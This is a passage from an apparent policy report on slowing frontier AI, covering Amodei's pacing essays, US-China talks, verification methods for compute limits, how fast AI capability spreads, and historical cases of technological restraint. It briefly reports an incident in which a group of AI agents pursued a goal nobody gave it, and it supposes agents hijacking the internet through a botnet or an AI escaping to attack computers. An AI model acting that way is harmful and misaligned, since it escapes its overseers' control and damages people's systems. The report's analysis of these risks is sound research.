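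On 12 September Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

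Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now believes that even an extra year or two, used for alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
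2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. The other steps depend on rivals, and Amodei warns that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

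Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic but also rents it data centres, wrote "Dario is right". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but didn't want the industry to regulate itself, especially not under the guidance of the company that was winning.

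*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, gives more detailed proposals. It still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would begin with a voluntary wait of 14 days, alongside the six-week delay to its next pre-training run.

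The effect on the pace of AI would probably be small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A wait of 14 days would delay it by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout. The pre-training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. These estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges.

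Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticized the 14-day wait. He assumed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous system, in which case the waits would total twelve weeks.

### Asking for a brake while racing

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the central complaint was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February decision. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed the statement, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signers within a week.

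Amodei's essay of 30 November defends Anthropic, though he did not write it as an answer to the statement. He believes that several developers can already build powerful AI, so it matters how they build it. He argues that a careful company at the front can show that safer practices are possible and make others copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, often become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

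Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this concession undermines the strategy. Anthropic's example encourages rivals to adopt its safety practices, but also to race towards superintelligence, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. Amodei admits in a footnote that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though he thinks it works less well.

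A developer can call for a joint slowdown while racing without being a hypocrite. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can sincerely prefer a joint slowdown to a race and still prefer racing to slowing alone. But a developer that never expected a joint slowdown, and only wanted to look responsible, would do the same. Outsiders therefore can't learn much from a developer's statements and should pay more attention to what it gives up, which so far is not a lot. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news of its waiting period, so investors apparently did not expect it to be expensive.

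### Washington and Beijing

President Trump responded to the companies with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred name for AI). According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed but described it as only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The evaluators could become part of a system for verifying a slowdown, but the companies did not agree to slow down.

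The government was stricter in practice than this suggests. In June it had forced Anthropic to suspend two Claude models for several weeks. *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (Axios, 2026) reported that officials privately thought a completely hands-off policy was untenable.

Talks with China have also begun. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round. If an American AI escaped and attacked Chinese computers, the channel could help Washington convince Beijing that the attack was an accident. But the channel would not show either government how fast the other was building AI.

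Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The two countries are still far from agreeing to limits that inspectors could check.

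American export controls complicate any bargain. Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips, and Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, repeated the demand for chip controls when his September essay appeared. The controls help preserve the American lead, which in Amodei's view gives American companies room to be careful. They might also give China something to bargain for. But a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the United States wants China to slow down and does not intend to do so itself.

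### The plan in "AI 2040"

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, who hope to delay superintelligence until 2040, think the United States should act first. In Lifland's account, it would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The deal could follow Plan A, the slowdown agreement in the group's July scenario "AI 2040", or Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

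If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would turn to Plan B. It would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead, and would try to slow China down by other means.

Pausing first makes most sense in a stag hunt, where China would also prefer to slow together but fears that the Americans are racing. A visible American pause that sacrificed some progress could then change its mind. In a prisoner's dilemma, a pause would only give China time to catch up, unless the United States could also offer inspections and a credible threat to resume. Scher and colleagues estimate that China would catch up in about six months, so the time at risk is limited to about that.

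Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how long a slowdown the world needs. Amodei hopes that a year or two of alignment work would make a large difference. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown he wants is probably impossible unless China slows down too. He would also rather limit the compute that companies may use for AI research than block a model until its safety measures are good enough, because scientists are still poor at judging when they are.

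### How each side could check

A government checking on a rival would need to know where the chips are, what they are computing and whether anyone has a secret project. No single method covers all three. The readiness estimates in this table are rough.

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Where the large data centres are | Hidden sites; little about what the chips compute | In use now |
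| Chip registers | Who should have each chip, and where | Chips already sold or smuggled | Feasible for new chips, patchy for old ones |
| Inspections | Whether a site matches its owner's declaration | Undeclared sites; trade and military secrets | Feasible once states agree on access |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and broken rules | Staff may lie or fear punishment | Feasible where staff can speak freely |
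| Network monitoring | Whether many chips are working on one training run | Training methods that need less communication | Needs development and testing |
| On-chip monitoring | How much a chip computes, and perhaps for what | Tampering; older chips may lack the features | Needs the most development |

A register is more useful if somebody can confirm where the chips are. One way is to have a trusted server send a chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server.

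Network monitoring works because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, while separate copies of a finished model need to exchange little data. Inspectors could measure the traffic between groups of chips or limit the capacity of the cables that connect them.

With on-chip monitoring, the hardware could keep a record of a training run, and inspectors could repeat only parts of the run to check whether the declared program produces the recorded weights. If a tenth of the record were false and they repeated 20 pieces chosen at random, the chance of missing every false piece would be about 12 per cent. However, they would learn nothing about chips the developer had left out of the record.

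Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND concluded in 2025 that states could eventually combine several largely independent verification methods, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. A monthly inspection could also miss an entire training run, because a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than twelve days.

The waiting period that Amodei proposes would be especially hard to check from outside. A model helping to design its successor runs inference, just as it would for a customer, and the chips' location and power consumption look much the same. Someone has to read the company's internal records and talk to its staff. Amodei would give this job to embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence in the autumn. A rival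 government would have to take the evaluators' word for anything the company redacted, or ask to send its own inspectors, whom Anthropic would have much more reason to keep out.

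## How fast the ability to build advanced AI spreads

A ban, a pause or a joint slowdown holds only while few people are able to break it. The claim that nobody can stop AI therefore depends partly on how soon a smaller company, a poorer country or a private group can do what only the leading companies can do now. Researchers have tried to measure one part of this, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given ability falls. Their estimates range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60 per year.

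### Measuring algorithmic progress

The most cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and co-authors. They measured how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, then fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses the result, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell almost threefold a year. The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2 to 6 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gave that range in February.

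The 2024 study covers only pre-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) looks at newer models and includes the gains from post-training. For each of a dozen or so levels on an index of test scores, Scher found the least compute any model needed to reach that level, and measured how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell by a factor of about 60 a year on average across levels, with a median of 16. Scher's best guess for the true figure was 20, with an 80 per cent chance that it lay between 2 and 200.

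The estimates varied widely between levels. At one level, the compute needed seemed to fall 30,000-fold in a year, partly because the first model to reach it was Grok 3, on which xAI had used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, a difference too large to come from a week of progress. A commenter objected that such cases made the method unreliable, so Scher removed Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model. The average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter then gave a forecast for one level that implied a thirteenfold fall over the next year, which is much closer to Scher's figure than to threefold.

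Scher measured how fast followers catch up, and catching up is probably easier than going first. A follower knows that the system can be built, may have read how to build it, and can train on the leader's outputs. A government worried about the spread of an existing ability should include these advantages in its estimate. An estimate of how soon a small group could build a system that nobody has built yet should probably use a lower figure than Scher's.

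Later models also have an advantage on tests because their developers have had time to train for them. And some of the compute saved in training is used up in running the model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out seven and a half months after the much larger Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall about 40-fold in a year. But the newer model writes out so much more reasoning that it costs more to use.

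Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reviewed all these estimates and settled on a fall of about 10 times a year for all stages of training combined, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho added that this estimate might change from day to day. That caution is justified, because newer data had widened the range around the 2024 estimate to between 1.5 and 64, and in 2025 Ho and other colleagues got 6, 10 or 20 times a year depending on the method. Parker Whitfill also pointed out that the 2024 method could be badly wrong if the developers with the most compute have better or worse methods than everyone else in the same year. Most of the evidence fits a fall of several times a year, but it doesn't support a more exact figure.

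### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most of these estimates are based on the assumption that a better method reduces the compute needed for a given result by the same factor in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small Transformers and small LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

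They then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A later correction to the balance between model size and training data reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements they included reduce it by a combined factor of only 2.6. The total reduction is a factor of about 3,400. A developer who trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained a factor of perhaps 20 from the same improvements, less than the gain from faster chips over the same period.

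The figure of 352 is shaky because the LSTM experiments stopped short of 10¹⁷ FLOP, and it assumes the trend continues over a further factor of 100,000 in compute. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test better training data, which may matter more than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they improved efficiency 1.57 times a year, or about fifteenfold over six years. A threefold yearly improvement would have multiplied efficiency by more than 700 over the same period.

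A small developer who trains a model from scratch has therefore probably gained much less than the headline estimates imply. But few small developers need to start from scratch. Anyone who downloads a large open-weight model benefits from methods that work only at large scale, because another company has already paid for the training run.

### How long a limit on training would last

Suppose training a model with a certain ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, roughly as much as the largest runs whose compute outsiders can estimate. The draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year, a run within the limit could produce the ability after log 100 ÷ log *r* years.

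Governments would face a harder problem once a single card that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second could do the training in a year. Such a card performs about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, so the compute needed for training would first have to fall by a factor of about 32,000.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the ability takes 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until one card can train it in a year |
|---|---|---|
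| 2 times | 6.6 | 15 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 20 times | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.5 |

The table assumes that research continues at the same rate throughout. That is a big assumption in the last column, since nobody knows whether a 32,000-fold saving is possible for a given ability, or whether one card would have enough memory. (Byrnes expects brain-like AI to get there in a single step.)

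It also assumes that researchers can keep running large experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses earlier figures from Gundlach and colleagues to work out what might happen if they couldn't. While training runs were growing, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. For somebody who never used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled only every 13 months. At that pace, the ability in the example would take about 7 years to come within the treaty's limit and 16 years to reach a single card. Even this may be too fast, because nearly all of the slower progress came from the switch to Transformers, and there may not be another invention like that.

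There is evidence on the other side. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. About half would still have been possible if everyone had been limited to eight H100 chips. *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, used one machine with eight much older chips. All its experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about eleven hours at full capacity. If losing half the innovations halved the pace of progress, every time in the table would double, but progress would not stop.

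Barnett could count only published experiments, and failed attempts use compute too. Among innovations that need training runs, the compute used for experiments has also grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and the treaty's limit would then block about half of them.

The two sets of results are compatible, since a small group can discover a method whose main benefits appear only in training runs that it can't afford. Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would last longer than its advocates have assumed, and that the accompanying limits on research would be less necessary. The results also pose a problem for plans such as "AI 2040", which would let training runs grow to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing the improvement of methods, because larger runs make better methods easier to notice.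 If nobody had invented the Transformer by now, somebody would surely notice its advantage, since even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a factor of a hundred at today's scale.

### How DeepSeek caught up with o1

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published o1's test scores but not its training method, and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper explaining how it trained the model.

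The method was fairly simple. DeepSeek started with V3, an ordinary language model it had released the previous month. It gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers. As training continued, the model began to write longer solutions and go back over its own mistakes. DeepSeek also used R1's solutions to train six smaller models, some of them based on Meta's Llama, and released those too.

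Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-4 two years earlier. An article listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. If the compute needed has since fallen only threefold a year, a developer could now train an equally capable model with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what the draft treaty would allow.

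The knowledge seems to have spread in several ways. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in V3, and the rest came from other people's published research. The training method for o1 did not stay secret for long. DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described similar approaches on the same day, so any strong team that knew o1 existed could probably have worked out the idea.

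Distillation may also have helped. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said that R1 had not learned from reasoning written by those models, but acknowledged that V3's training text, which came from the web, probably included some AI-generated material. Ho thinks fast progress in methods makes R1 much less mysterious, especially if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation, though outsiders can't tell how much it used.

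DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips and employed a large team of capable engineers. R1 is therefore good evidence that a well-funded company can reproduce a secret method within months, but much weaker evidence about what a university group could do. Once the weights were public, though, a university group only had to download them. R1 may also be an unusually favourable case, because *How far behind are open models* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of its release.

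### Other ways out of a laboratory

By publishing less, companies can slow one of the ways this ability spreads. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that smaller developers could progress considerably more slowly if a leading company keeps its best data and methods to itself, or develops methods that work only with its own models and hardware. Smaller developers would still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stopped altogether.

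Keeping a discovery secret doesn't prevent others from making it independently. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out what is now called RSA encryption, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT found it for themselves four years later.

People take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including what their old employer tried without success. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, which became one of OpenAI's closest competitors. All eight inventors of the Transformer have left Google at some point, several of them to start AI companies. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, doesn't let employers forbid staff to join a competitor. These moves matter, but nobody has worked out how many months a departing researcher saves a rival.

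Some information gets out of AI companies through leaks and theft. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. There may be other thefts that nobody has noticed.

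Distillation can save a great deal of compute. In one early example that Ho cites, researchers trained a small model called DistilBERT on the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A developer can make this harder by checking its customers' identities, but it can't stop selling answers without giving up its business.

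The saving doesn't count the compute that went into the larger model, and distillation alone mostly helps a developer match what someone else has already achieved. If a treaty stopped the largest training runs, followers would soon run out of better models to learn from. Scher's 60-fold rate would then fall, because it includes the help that followers get from leaders.

### The lag between closed and open-weight models

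An open-weight release spreads an ability faster than any of these channels, and researchers have measured that spread better. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models of 2026 had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had been three months the previous October, and Raschka compared the models in early December 2026 and again found a lag of about three months.

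Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in some abilities that governments worry about. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The best open-weight model in that field was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the British government's AI institute had found a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months.

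The measured lag also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers of open models may be training for the public questions, so the shorter figures probably understate the lag somewhat.

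All of these figures depend on a few companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to train. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek kept the weights of their new models private, the lag would begin to grow. Nobody could take back the models already released, but a government that wanted to slow the spread of new ones would need to persuade only a handful of companies.

### Why the largest developers stay ahead

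The leaders' advantage need not disappear as the ability to build advanced AI spreads, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better methods and cheaper chips let more people reach a given level of AI capability (the "access effect"). The same improvements also let every developer, including the leaders, get more from its existing budget (the "performance effect").

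Suppose a large developer can use 10²⁶ FLOP and a small one 10²⁴, and methods improve tenfold. The small developer can now do what used to take 10²⁵ FLOP, and the large one can do what would have taken 10²⁷. The small developer gains abilities it lacked before but is still a hundredfold behind. If the most useful methods work best at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, the large developer gains more than tenfold.

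Leaders have also raised their spending faster than others. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a small developer with a fixed budget falls further behind each year even as its own models improve. Pilz and colleagues note an exception for tasks on which performance can't improve much further. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program adds little and latecomers catch up completely.

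Toner's adaptation buffer depends on this head start. But once a dangerous ability has spread, it remains dangerous even if the largest companies have built more capable systems.

### Chips are slower to spread

Chips are still the main thing most would-be developers lack. Few factories make the most advanced ones, and relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. A country that wanted to make its own chips would wait a long time, since new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold.

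Some chips have certainly reached buyers they were not meant for. In March 2026 CNN reported that US prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia AI chips to China. The charge had not yet been proven. If all of that money had gone to H100s at the 2025 price, it would have bought about 80,000 of them, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly two weeks. The real number would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts. Chips also spread legally. In May the United States cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the H100.

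Distributed training could make small groups of chips more useful. Ordinary training needs very fast connections between chips, so they usually sit in one building. With newer methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, each group of chips trains separately for hundreds of steps before sharing its updates to the model. In 2026 researchers trained a model with 72 billion weights on computers scattered across the internet, whose owners did not have to trust one another.

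The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. Running at full capacity for a year, 16 H100s perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, so about 200 such sites could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in that time. The chips would cost around $100 million. In practice it would take more sites, because slow connections between them waste some of the work. A state or a rich company could attempt this, but a hobbyist could not. An informer or an unusual electricity bill at any of the 200 sites could also lead to the project's discovery. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or having internet providers look for the pattern of traffic that such training produces, though a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

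Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. The biggest cluster that the treaty would leave unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has about 1.3 terabytes of memory, which is just about enough to hold one of the largest open-weight models. Smaller models are also improving quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models of no more than a year earlier.

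### Can AI replace the experts?

A group with money and chips has also needed researchers who have trained large models before, and such people are scarce. That may change if open-weight models match Claude's research skills, because a new group could then download much of the expertise it would otherwise have to recruit.

But even when a model proposes a better training method, testing it takes chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise a model's abilities only as far as the available compute allows. In that case, a sudden, large improvement in algorithms would achieve little until somebody built more data centres.

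According to Ho, AI systems that improve their own efficiency could make each advance arrive sooner than the last if doubling all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency. Some estimates of the gain are above this threshold and others are below it. Ho leans towards thinking a shortage of compute would hold this process back, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year at about 15 per cent. At that speed, the ability in the worked example would reach a single card in less than a year.

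The shortage might matter less for improvements in data. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that much of the past progress came from trying out a new collection of text and measuring the result, which automated researchers could do well. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow the process by which AI speeds up its own development, but probably not stop it.

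Automated research would help the leaders most at first. A company with 100,000 chips can run thousands of times as many artificial researchers as a group with 16, and it has the newest model months before anyone else. The small group would need fewer experts, but for now it would still need someone to decide which results to believe and more chips for experiments.

### What nobody has measured

Finished models spread within months, and a published method spreads as fast as engineers can read about it and try it. Even a secret method may stay secret only until a competent rival learns that it works. The ability to train a leading model from scratch spreads much more slowly, because it requires both thousands of chips and people who know how to use them.

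Much of what would settle the argument is still unknown. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they spend on post-training, so outsiders cannot tell how fast post-training methods are improving, although much recent progress has come from them. No one has a reliable count of smuggled chips or stolen weights. A strict worldwide limit on compute has never been tried, so every estimate of how much one would slow research comes from years when the compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year.

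## Whether societies have refused powerful technologies before

Nobody has tried a strict worldwide limit on AI, so people on both sides argue from earlier technologies. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the boldest case that such limits fail. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is a different person from Peter Barnett, who wrote *The Closing Window*.)

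### The claim that the course of technology is fixed

The Mechanize founders think societies end up with much the same inventions in much the same order, whatever anyone decides. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where the water still reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

Part of their evidence is that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process smelters still use to make aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies with no contact also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been cut off from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, tax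 officials and a standing army.

Matthew Barnett and colleagues draw the rest of their evidence from past attempts at restraint. They accept that many countries held back nuclear power, but only because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. They think a fairer test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite international efforts to stop them. Britain banned the export of industrial machines in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. They don't count human cloning as a real exception, because a country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. They conclude that people can delay or regulate a technology that gives its owners a quick and overwhelming advantage, but can't forgo it.

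The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. Its authors earn money by speeding up automation, and they would find it easier to hire people who think automation is coming anyway. That is a reason to check their evidence carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The simultaneous inventions show that stopping one inventor achieves little. If Bell had given up, Gray would have patented the telephone. But nobody was trying to stop both of them, so we can't infer from this example what a law against telephones would have done. A list of inventions also leaves out whatever people could have invented but didn't. The Aztec example has a similar weakness, because hardly anyone wants to prevent irrigation. The argument therefore depends mostly on the cases in which somebody tried to hold a technology back.

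### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) makes a similar but more careful claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, people will sooner or later obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", unless scientific and technological development effectively stops.

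The reasoning is that general progress makes neglected projects easier. Suppose governments refused for a century to fund human brain scanning. Companies would still build better microscopes for medicine and better computers for other uses. Eventually, a single laboratory might be able to scan a complete brain as a small side project.

Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop some technology but never do so, even though other research continued.

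The conjecture doesn't specify when or in what order technologies will be invented, so a ban that lasted 200 years and then failed would be consistent with it. Bostrom allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or not at all. He also notes that people who obtain a capability may never use it. The conjecture therefore counts against a permanent ban on AI while other science continues, but it doesn't support the claim that delay is impossible or pointless.

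### The reply from restraint

*Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) answered the Mechanize essay three weeks later. Drago also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI meant to help individuals stay employed.

Drago's favourite counterexample is the wheel. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, and the Incas used llamas to carry goods but never to pull wagons. His other main example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar panels for years while they were uncompetitive, and solar power is now about as cheap as power from fossil fuels.

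Neither example is quite a refusal. The wheel shows that a useful invention can go unused for centuries, but there is no sign that the Aztecs thought carts were dangerous. Governments can make a technology arrive sooner, as they did with solar power, but the world still burns a great deal of coal.

He is more convincing when he calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable. If a technology is developed, defenders of the position can say that it offered a decisive advantage, and if it isn't, they can say that it didn't. To test the position, one has to find technologies that people at the time expected to bring a large advantage, and then see whether they were developed.

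Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that people slowed down out of caution. American regulators stopped human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can also be slow without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace guesses that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people think.

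Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, describes many more cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Japan's rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but the United States never built it. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget weapons that were planned but never built. In a later comment, he put the number of candidate cases at about 160, many of which still needed proper study.

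It is often hard to say why a government ended a weapons project. Some governments dropped a weapon because they feared it, and others because it was expensive or seemed unlikely to work. Only the cases of fear are evidence that people can refuse something they want.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks at three cases in more depth. The largest is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost only a thousandth of that, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. In another case, drug companies could have tested Covid-19 vaccines sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers with the virus, but no one ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way.

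Those are enormous sums to forgo, but it isn't clear that anyone could have collected them. Everyone benefits from a cooler planet, so no company can sell that benefit. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation. AI companies charge for their models, so they have a financial incentive that an investor in geoengineering would lack.

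### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a good test because everyone could see their advantage beforehand. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 or 20 countries might have them by the 1970s.

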